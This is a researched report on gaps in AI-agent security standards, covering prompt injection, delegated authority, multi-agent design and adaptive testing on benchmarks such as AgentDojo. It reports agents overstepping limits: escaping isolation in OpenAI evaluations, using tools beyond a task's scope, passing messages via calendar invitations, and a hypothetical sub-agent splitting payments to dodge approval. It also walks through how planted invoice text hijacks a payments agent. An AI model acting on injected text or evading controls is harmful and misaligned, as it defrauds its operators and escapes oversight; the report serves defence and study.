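# Gaps in security standards for AI agents: adaptive testing, delegated authority and multi-agent design

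## How AI agents work and why they strain older security rules

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it call tools and act towards a goal. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as reading mail, running code or making a payment. Most security rules for software assume that developers decided in advance what a program would do, and that the person it works for is accountable for its use. An agent takes its direction partly from whatever text it reads, including text written by strangers, and it acts with real permissions. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the AI company Perplexity in response to a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that standards for such systems lack adaptive security benchmarks, policy models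 for delegating and limiting privileges, and guidance on building systems of several agents. These three gaps are hard to fill largely because of how agents work.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same basic pattern. The software around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a piece of text, and the model generates more tokens in reply. If the reply requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the reply is a message for the user, the loop ends. One request can take hundreds of tool calls. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so whatever the agent has read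 stays in the prompt until the software condenses the history to save space.

The model only produces text. Ordinary software carries out the actions the model requests, so other code could block an action before it is executed.

A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Every Friday, someone in finance asks it to pay the invoices that are due. One agent, the orchestrator, assigns parts of the task to two sub-agents. The research sub-agent reads the company's email, opens the attached invoices and checks them against purchase orders. The payments sub-agent can transfer money from the company's account. On a normal Friday, the research sub-agent calls its mail tool, then its purchase-order tool, and returns a short report with the supplier, amount and account number. The orchestrator passes those details to the payments sub-agent, which calls the transfer tool.

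The company is invented, but the example is realistic. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the invoice assistant.

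### A planted instruction

In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider tries to redirect an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. The attacker needs neither a password nor access to the company's systems. In the invoice example, the attacker emails a plausible bill as an attachment. The bill contains an instruction for the software, perhaps hidden from human readers, to use a different bank account for this supplier. The mail tool returns that instruction with the rest of the content. If the model follows it, the research sub-agent's report gives the attacker's account as the supplier's.

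After that, each step looks legitimate. The orchestrator receives a report from its own sub-agent, the payments sub-agent receives an order from its own orchestrator, and the bank receives a properly authenticated transfer.

False bank details can fool a human clerk too, and that is ordinary fraud. Prompt injection can do more, because the planted text can direct the agent to do anything its tools permit, such as searching the mailbox for contracts and sending out copies. David C (2025), a technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the potential damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

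### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Developers try to label text by its source. Items in the starting prompt for Codex carry a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest priority to lowest as system, developer, user and assistant. Tool output has its own label, and models learn in training to treat it as information rather than instructions. But the model receives the labels and the text together as one sequence of tokens. It has therefore learned the ranking, and no mechanism inside it enforces the order.

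SQL injection, an attack on databases, looks similar. Text that a visitor typed into a web form could end up as part of a command to the database. Parameterised queries fixed this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's input, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C warns against expecting an equivalent fix for language models. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently by design, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far.

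*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how role labels affect a model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning, and found that how the text sounded outweighed its label. With the correct labels, the reasoning passages scored 85 per cent on average as reasoning. They scored 83 per cent without any labels and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was relabelled as user text. In that last case, the same passages scored only 2 per cent as user text.

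That conversation was a case study on one small open model, but the researchers found the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data through an agent, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probe showed the least confusion to 70 per cent where it showed the most. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow labels more reliably, but the labels are still tokens, so any improvement is a matter of degree.

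Training may not be able to close the gap entirely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences built into the model. A long record of broken defences supports this strongly but does not prove it. The paper also points out that better separation of instructions from data would not solve everything, because an agent often has to follow instructions it finds along the way, in tool descriptions or add-on files. Somebody still has to decide which of these it should follow. For example, a supplier's invoice may ask the payer to quote a reference number. That instruction comes from an outsider, but the invoice assistant should follow it.

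### What can go wrong

Security engineers classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means that data and actions change only in authorised ways, and availability means that the system stays usable for the people who need it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) already used these categories, calling them unauthorised release, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use.

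Agents have failed to keep data confidential in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac application that allowed instructions from an untrusted document or website to enter the feature that stores a user's preferences. The application then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also use their procurement agent in a hypothetical example of an integrity failure. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted identity. Their availability example, also hypothetical, starts with a small coordination flaw rather than an attacker. The flaw makes several agents replan repeatedly and hand each other ambiguous subtasks,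 until the volume of tool calls and messages strains the system.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The 1975 tutorial opens with a part called *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, which lists eight design principles. Two of them recur throughout the literature on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Complete mediation means that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. The system therefore needs a dependable way to identify where each request came from, and designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check.

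For the invoice assistant, least privilege means giving the research sub-agent read access to one mailbox and no ability to move money. Complete mediation means that ordinary code checks each payment against a list of approved suppliers and accounts before the transfer tool runs. The planted passage could still corrupt the research report, but the transfer would fail the check as long as the list did not come from the email.

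Both principles are easy to get wrong. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but exempted one common network command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file could get secret keys off a developer's machine through that exemption. The paper counts this as a failure of least privilege because the agent did not need unrestricted use of every command at all times. In the six agencies' example of the shortcut that the 1975 tutorial cautioned against, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions it obtained at start-up, and an attacker exploits the stale approval.

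A more basic problem is that least privilege assumes the job is known in advance. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent is told its job in a sentence, and that job may change partway through. The easy solution is to grant broad permissions, but agents then use them. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gave an agent five tools, one of which could run any command on the machine. On a task that only required reading and writing files, the agent went beyond the task's scope in 4 of 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an agent can use permissions it doesn't need even when nobody is attacking.

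*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem that arises when a program gets its authority from one party and its instructions from another. It tells what Hardy called a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. It had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

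The compiler's code worked as its programmers intended. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and authorises its use. To send output to the billing file, a user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user would not have had.

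The payments sub-agent is such a deputy, because it holds the company's authority over the bank account and takes the payee from text that an outsider may have written. Li and colleagues identify the same pattern wherever an agent acting for a user can instruct a more privileged one. David C considers the language model a worse case than the compiler, because programmers can repair a compiler but a model is "inherently confusable". He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. He seems right about the model itself, but a transfer tool that accepts only tickets for approved suppliers would not rely on the model's judgement, just as Hardy's remedy did not rely on the compiler's.

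### Three assumptions that agents break

Older security mechanisms assume that code is separate from data, that software behaves largely predictably, and that a human acts slowly and is accountable for the result. Li and colleagues argue that agents break all three assumptions.

Engineers have always had to build the separation between code and data, because computers keep both in the same memory and many classic attacks exploit that. In an agent, plain text acts as code by influencing which tools run, and text the model generates during a task can become the prompt for the next step, so there is no obvious place to put that separation.

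Agents don't behave predictably because they choose their own sequence of steps. A reviewer can roughly list the states of a conventional payments program, but not those of an agent that chooses its next tool after reading an email. Agents can also behave unexpectedly without an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

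Desktop systems give people broad rights because most of them act in good faith, fear the consequences if they don't, and can do only limited damage in an hour. Agents work at machine speed, and nobody can discipline one. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal, the entity that receives permissions, as "the unit of accountability". If the payments sub-agent works under a finance clerk's login, the records show the clerk's name even though the clerk never saw the account number. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, listed accountability gaps among the new risks when it announced the six-agency guidance on 1 May.

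Sources disagree about how much of the older security discipline still applies to agents. The six agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, because they regard AI systems as IT systems. Li and colleagues call for new security abstractions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares a modern coding agent to an operating system without the protections that operating systems acquired through decades of attacks. Like an operating system, the agent allocates the machine's resources, controls what other programs can reach and keeps its state between sessions. These positions differ less than they seem to. The principles of 1975 still describe what the invoice assistant needs, but engineers lack dependable ways to apply them when tasks are given in everyday language and instructions can be mixed in with the mail the agent reads.

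### Standards, frameworks, benchmarks and controls

Standards, frameworks, benchmarks and controls turn such principles into practice, but people often use these terms loosely. A standard is a published set of requirements against which someone can check a product or an organisation. For example, TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. A framework organises the work of finding and managing risks, and usually lets the user decide what counts as passing. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A control is a single technical or organisational safeguard, such as a rule that a second person must approve any payment to a new account.

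A standard, a control, a minimum benchmark score or the use of a framework is compulsory only if a law, a regulator's order or a contract requires it. Otherwise, all four are advice. NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems is a set of voluntary guidelines (Finadium, *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems*), and the six agencies "strongly recommend" their measures. The company with the invoice assistant could adopt none of this advice and keep using the assistant, unless a law or contract prevents it.

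## What existing standards cover and what they leave out

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares sixteen security and governance frameworks for AI. Some are guides for managers on organising their work on risk, some are catalogues of attacks, and a few recommend particular controls. A company that wanted to run the invoice assistant could follow most of them closely and still not know whether an instruction planted in a supplier's bill could make the assistant move the company's money.

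### Risk management and catalogues of attacks

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risk. Under Map, it works out what could go wrong in its own setting. Under Measure, it tests for those problems, and under Manage, it acts on the results. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with twelve categories of risk and suggested actions for each. The profile lists prompt injection as an information security risk. The suggested actions include vetting component suppliers and red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find weaknesses.

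A company that applied all this to the invoice assistant would make someone responsible for the risk, record that outsiders can put text in front of the agent, and test for injection before launch. It would still have to decide how hard the testers should try, how many successful attacks it could tolerate, and which sub-agent may pay whom. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a gap between governance obligations and technical controls. The gap is partly deliberate, because NIST wrote the framework for every kind of AI system and organisation.

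The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, names attacks on predictive systems, such as poisoning the training data, and on generative systems, including indirect prompt injection. It also describes mitigations, such as marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), under the new number SP 2400-102, and invited comments until 18 December. Hamin and four co-authors intend it as a common language for later standards and practice guides. It gives engineers shared terms for describing the attack on the invoice assistant, but no criteria an auditor could use to pass or fail the assistant.

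MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. ATLAS includes real cases and mitigations, and MITRE keeps adding to it. A security team could use ATLAS to check that it has a defence against each technique that applies to its agent. According to Nguyen and colleagues, ATLAS does not prescribe how to monitor for these attacks.

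### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its list of common flaws in web applications, has written a similar list for agents, whose current edition is the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*. The table applies the list's ten risks to the invoice assistant.

| OWASP risk | A possible case in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A hidden passage in a bill gives the agent a new aim |
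| Tool misuse | The agent uses its transfer tool for a payment nobody wanted |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker who controls one sub-agent gains the company's access to the bank |
| Agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities | A compromised add-on alters the invoices it processes |
| Unexpected code execution | Text from an attachment runs as a command |
| Memory and context poisoning | The agent stores a false account number and uses it again next month |
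| Insecure inter-agent communication | An outsider forges a message from the research sub-agent |
| Cascading failures | One false report leads several agents to act wrongly |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A clerk approves a bad transfer because the agent presents it confidently |
| Rogue agents | The agent deletes backups to reduce costs |

OWASP illustrates many of the risks with real incidents. Its entry on tool misuse, for example, includes a case in which Amazon's coding assistant ran destructive commands after a malicious extension switched on automatic approval for every tool.

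The Top 10 belongs to a set of five OWASP documents. The set also recommends controls, including short-lived credentials, a way to roll back poisoned memory, and a checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs. The set includes MAESTRO, a method for modelling threats to agent systems.

OWASP recommends digital signatures, fixed formats and protection against replay for messages between agents. These controls would stop an outsider from forging a report by the research sub-agent, but not the attack described earlier, in which the genuine sub-agent sends a correctly signed and formatted report with the wrong account number. The checkpoint in front of the transfer tool could stop the payment only if the company had given it a rule about where account numbers may come from.

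### European and international documents

ETSI TS 104 223 (2025) groups its baseline requirements by the stages of a system's life, from design to retirement. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so an auditor who uses it examines the organisation's procedures more than the behaviour of any one agent.

ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, published a framework in 2023 with three layers. The bottom layer covers ordinary IT security, with access control based on ISO/IEC 27002, the international catalogue of information security controls. The middle layer adds threats specific to machine learning, and the top layer gives advice for sectors such as energy and health. Nguyen and colleagues find that the framework covers poisoned training data well but gives no guidance on prompt injection or trust between agents. The UK's National Cyber Security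 Centre and its partners issued their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* also in 2023. The guidelines mention prompt injection but not the problem of one agent relying on another. Both documents were written before today's kind of agents were common.

### NIST's request for information

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) requested public comment on securing AI agents. It asked which threats distinguish agents from other software, how mature the defences are, how to assess an agent's security, how to restrict and monitor the environment an agent runs in, and where research should focus. The comment period, under docket NIST-2025-0035, closed on 9 March.

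NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, while the request was still open. It also has a project on agent identity at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence and a series of control overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI.

Later in the year, US agencies began to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two NIST documents from the autumn bear directly on agent security. The draft taxonomy of November supplies vocabulary, and *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST published in October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, gives voluntary advice on incidents. Neither is a security benchmark, a model for delegating authority or a design guide for multi-agent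 systems, the three things Li and colleagues had found missing in March.

### The three gaps

Li and colleagues, at Perplexity and Purdue University, begin with measurement because, they argue, nobody can systematically improve what they cannot measure. A static benchmark can make a system look safer than it is, because a defence that blocks known attack patterns often fails when the attacker can take many steps and choose any method. They therefore want tests that adapt the attacks to the particular defence.

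They also find that most evaluations of whether a model respects the ranking of its instructions use conflicts that hardly matter for security, such as whether to reply in capitals or in another language. A model could do well on these tests and still follow a planted instruction to change a bank account.

Li and colleagues also want better benchmarks for the defences around the model, including filters that try to detect malicious text. They point to the base-rate problem. Suppose the invoice assistant reads 10,000 attachments, of which 5 contain planted instructions, and its filter catches all 5 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 100 of its 105 alarms are then false. If the company discards everything flagged, 20 genuine bills go unpaid for every attack the filter stops. A test set that was half malicious would not reveal this problem, because about 99 per cent of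 the same filter's alarms would be correct.

The gap in delegation concerns how much authority one party passes to another. Developers increasingly connect agents through shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents exchange messages and tasks. Li and colleagues say the security provisions of both deal mainly with authentication and protecting data in transit. These provisions establish which agent is calling, but not how much of the user's authority that agent should have or whether it may pass any of it on.

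The US Department of Defense's 2025 guide to AI cyber security risk has the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the guide assumes administrators set access policy explicitly, whereas agents can end up granting each other authority during a conversation. As a starting point, Li and colleagues suggest role-based access control, which attaches permissions to a job role and was originally developed by NIST researchers for human users. They would combine it with a limit on the total risk an agent may take on. They call this a promising direction but report no test of it.

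Developers of multi-agent systems can already buy or download software with lists of allowed tools, isolated environments and filters. Li and colleagues find that this software generally lacks a full model for separating agents' privileges or controlling delegation along a chain of agents. They are particularly concerned about implicit delegation, in which one agent triggers another through a shared file or memory and nobody can trace a clear authorisation. They ask NIST for reference designs and for a layered architecture that developers and auditors could use as a checklist.

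The response also raises a problem outside the three gaps. Many products ask a person to confirm important actions, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Li and colleagues suggest that users set a tolerance for risk and that the agent ask only when an action exceeds it. This would reduce the number of requests, but if the model estimates the risk after reading an attacker's text, the attacker may be able to influence the estimate.

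Perplexity sells agents and says that millions of people and thousands of businesses use its systems. It therefore knows how agents fail in practice, but it also has an interest in guidance that makes customers comfortable with them. In its response, Perplexity asks for research, reference models and best practices, and does not propose binding limits on what companies may deploy. Yet it also concedes that a sufficiently adaptive attacker can get around any single defence, which is unlikely to help it sell agents. Its diagnosis is an expert judgement, and the response contains no systematic comparison of standards to support it. Other organisations with different interests reached partly similar conclusions.

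### What other respondents put first

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models and sells agents built on them, says that agent security is improving but agrees that there is no accepted way to measure by how much. As a result, organisations in regulated sectors cannot judge whether the risk of prompt injection is acceptable in their own use.

Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. He finds that NIST's general security frameworks do not address the relations between user, developer, platform, agent and sub-agents, or specify whose authority prevails when they conflict. This is close to the delegation gap. He also says that the frameworks do not cover harm from interactions between agents that each behave as designed, and that certifying agents one at a time therefore gives a false sense of security.

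All three responses keep the older principles of least privilege, isolation and logging. They differ over the most urgent addition.

Anthropic first asks for vocabulary, arguing that NIST's documents have no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions, has not been compromised by an attacker and still does harm. In one example, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. A third agent, told to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, deletes both groups, although the user wanted to delete only that person's emails from the last month. The agent's reading is arguably the more literal one, which shows how hard it would be to write a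 definition that separates an agent's failure from a badly worded request.

Anthropic finds the same omission in several NIST documents. AI 100-2 excludes failures that come from design flaws. NIST's guidance on the misuse of AI models covers only deliberate misuse, and its guide to secure development excludes deployment and operation. Its guide to incident response, SP 800-61, gives seven sample incidents, and each one begins with "an attacker". An early draft of the generative AI profile listed misaligned or badly specified goals as a risk, but NIST removed this from the final version. Anthropic considers each of these decisions reasonable for its own document, but as a result none of the documents covers an agent's own choices.

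Mallah concentrates on controls. He wants permissions to be explicitly granted, limited to defined actions, non-transferable and set to expire by default. He would cap how many agents an agent may create without fresh human approval. He also insists that the main controls be deterministic and sit outside the model, because a second model that supervises the first may be vulnerable to the same attacks. Li and colleagues likewise want at least one deterministic layer, but they make it the last layer of a stack that also relies on filters and better-trained models.

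As Mallah argues, a deterministic control cannot be deceived because it does not reason, but it can still let a deceived agent act. The agent with the calendar invitation would pass every permission check, because it had permission to edit the calendar. Ordinary code enforces exactly the policy it has, and the hard part is writing a policy that captures what the user meant to allow.

The respondents also disagree about how well current agents apply known defences. Li and colleagues call lists of allowed tools and human confirmation the most mature layer of defence and say production systems widely use them. Mallah says companies understand permission limits and audit logs well but severely neglect them in current agents. Both could be right, because a product's list of allowed tools can include far too many. Neither response gives figures that would resolve the disagreement.

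The differences over the role of government are sharper. Anthropic warns that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best, and believes market incentives broadly favour security because large customers demand it. Mallah wants developers to disclose every component of an agent system in a mandatory "AI Bill of Materials". He also says companies cannot be trusted to assess themselves and that people without a commercial interest should identify the risks. Each position is what one would expect from the organisation that holds it. The measurement gap gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's view of market incentives, since customers can reward better security only if they can recognise it.

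Anthropic also said the threats it listed came from its own research and red-teaming, not from observed incidents. It expected attackers to turn to agents later, once agents held more valuable access than phishing or ransomware could provide. Li and colleagues were already citing recorded vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects models to local files and messaging services. One let an attacker take over a user's machine after a single click, without involving the language model. It was an ordinary software flaw, made more dangerous by the assistant's access. A benchmark that only tested the model's resistance to planted text would have missed it.

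### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues, also responding to NIST's request, tried to measure the gaps. They listed 193 threats to multi-agent systems, grouped into nine categories, and scored each of the sixteen frameworks on every threat. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means direct and specific mitigation. They count a threat as covered if the score is 2 or more.

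| Framework | Threats covered (score 2 or 3) | Direct mitigation (score 3) |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic security documents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Department of Defense generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services authors | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP covers the most, 65.3 per cent of the 193 threats, but mostly indirectly. It offers direct mitigation for 28 of them. The AI RMF covers 48.7 per cent. Responsible AI guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, part of the US Department of Defense, cover the least, at 6.2 per cent.

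The threshold for coverage is low. The US Government Accountability Office published an AI accountability framework for federal agencies in 2021, before language-model agents were in common use. Nguyen and colleagues say that it contains no specific technical controls. It still counts as covering 40.9 per cent of the threats, because general duties such as keeping records and supervising systems qualify as moderate guidance. A company that read these percentages as a measure of protection would badly overestimate how well it was protected.

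The sixteen frameworks are weakest on non-determinism, meaning threats that arise because an agent may act differently each time it runs. Their average score in this category is 1.231, where 1 is the lowest possible. Data leakage is next lowest, at 1.340. The low score for non-determinism is consistent with Mallah's complaint that existing frameworks assume fixed relations between input and output. Non-determinism also matters for testing, because an agent that resists an attack once may not resist it the next time.

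The paper's abstract contains a claim that its own tables contradict. It says that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. But if a framework covered no more than half of the threats in a category, its average there could not exceed 2, even if every covered threat scored 3:

½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

The tables show averages above 2 in five categories, including OWASP's 2.16 on identity and provenance and 2.12 on memory poisoning, and MITRE ATLAS's 2.09 on trust exploitation. In each of these, the framework must therefore cover more than half of the threats. The abstract may misstate a different finding, that no category averages as high as 1.6 across all sixteen frameworks. The authors treat 1.6 as the level at which most frameworks provide meaningful coverage.

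The list of threats also has weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues wrote a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters and used a generative AI model to search it for threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One certified professional did the initial expert review, and the team organised the results into 193 main items. They warn that these are plausible threats, not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities. All the items are weighted equally, so a planted instruction in an email counts as much as an obscure fault in a particular planning algorithm.

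NIST's scores have another problem. The researchers instructed the model to explain how each threat differed from risks that NIST had already addressed, naming the AI RMF and AI 100-2 as examples. They did this to concentrate on what is new about multi-agent systems, but it also means that they scored the AI RMF on a list that deliberately left out much of what it covers. Its score of 48.7 per cent gives some indication of how well it fits newer threats but very little of its overall value.

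Every framework receives the lowest score on the same five items. Three concern Monte Carlo tree search and hierarchical task networks, specialised planning methods that the ordinary agent loop does not need. A fourth concerns the exploitation of efficiency measures and resource limits. The fifth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a leftover category, and it is hard to see how any framework could address it directly. The study supports the general claim that existing documents give mostly indirect help with multi-agent systems, but its exact percentages and rankings are much less certain. Its sixteen frameworks also do not include the ETSI and ISO/IEC documents or the six agencies' guidance of May 2026.

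### The October 2026 incident practices

In March, Anthropic asked for a way to describe harm caused by an agent that nobody had attacked. Seven months later, NIST, NSA and CISA supplied a term that covers much of it, "control incident". They define this as an incident in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures its operator has imposed. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without causing one.

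The document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say some of it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. To prepare, the agencies advise organisations to apply least privilege, confine communication between agents to intended channels, route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build a way to stop an agent quickly. They also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

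The definition leaves out actions caused by prompt injection. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. According to a footnote, an action that follows an injected instruction counts as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor.

The reason seems to be that the agencies separate control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the problem, from cyber security incidents, where a system or its information is the target. In prompt injection, an outsider sets the goal and the agent carries it out, so the event resembles an ordinary attack, for which NIST already has guidance. An incident can also be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without anyone telling it to.

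A bad payment can be an attack or a control incident, depending on its cause. If the invoice assistant pays the wrong account because a bill contained a planted instruction, that is an attack. It is a control incident if the payments sub-agent splits a large invoice into small transfers to avoid the approval limit and nobody suggested it. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples.

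Some of Anthropic's cases fit the definition better than others. The agent that sent a message through a calendar invitation probably broke an implicit policy, because its operator had withheld access to email. The agent that worked out salaries may have broken one too. The new term does not clearly apply to the agent that deleted too many emails, because that agent was following an instruction, though it had misunderstood it.

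The distinction is useful for learning from incidents, because an agent that evades controls by itself calls for different research from one that acts on a forged instruction. It is harder to apply during an investigation. Anthropic's response describes how false information can stay in an agent's memory long after its source has disappeared. Investigators might then find an agent acting on strange information in its memory and be unable to tell whether an attacker planted it or the agent drew a wrong conclusion. To classify such cases correctly, companies will need records of what the agent read and stored, as well as what it did.

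## Why fixed test sets overstate security

A static benchmark is a security test whose attack texts were fixed before anyone chose the defence under test. Li and colleagues warned NIST that such tests overstate security. Most of the evidence for that warning comes from experiments on one benchmark, AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024.

### How AgentDojo works

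*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains made-up data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, and tools that read and change it. The agent runs its normal loop and chooses its own tool calls.

A user task is a legitimate request. For example, one user task in the banking environment asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, which is close to what the invoice assistant does every Friday. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The researchers marked where the attack text goes, choosing places where an outsider could realistically write, such as the body of an email or a web page. They then paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

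| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment, such as whether money reached the attacker's account. A second language model could judge the outcome with less programming, but text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

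AgentDojo has three measures:

- Utility without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The attack success rate means little without the other two measures, because an agent that does nothing scores zero, the best possible result. An agent can also score low because it is too weak to carry out the attack. In the first tests, more capable models were easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to finish the attacker's task even after accepting it.

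Those first tests also showed that an attack's success can depend heavily on its wording, even when the agent and the attacker's goals stay the same. Against GPT-4o, a message that addressed both the user and the model by their correct names succeeded in 47.7 per cent of cases. Neutral wording succeeded in 45.8 per cent, but a message with the wrong name for the user succeeded in only 23.2 per cent.

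Debenedetti and colleagues argued that a fixed set of attacks would be of limited use, so they designed AgentDojo to let others add attacks tailored to new defences. Many developers of defences nevertheless tested against the attacks that came with AgentDojo.

### Saturation

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind technical report (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), says that fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. It describes AgentDojo and similar benchmarks as saturated since autumn 2025, meaning that the best systems score so well that the benchmarks no longer distinguish between them.

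Either the models had become secure, or they had only become good at resisting those particular attacks. Testers can find out which by writing new attacks for the same agent and tasks.

### What happened when testers wrote new attacks

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes early adaptive tests on an agent running Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random sample of the workspace user tasks, then measured them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases and the strongest new one in 81 per cent. Because the testers had set those tasks aside, the increase did not come simply from fitting the attacks to particular requests. The new attacks also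 worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and included Florian Tramèr, who had helped create AgentDojo.

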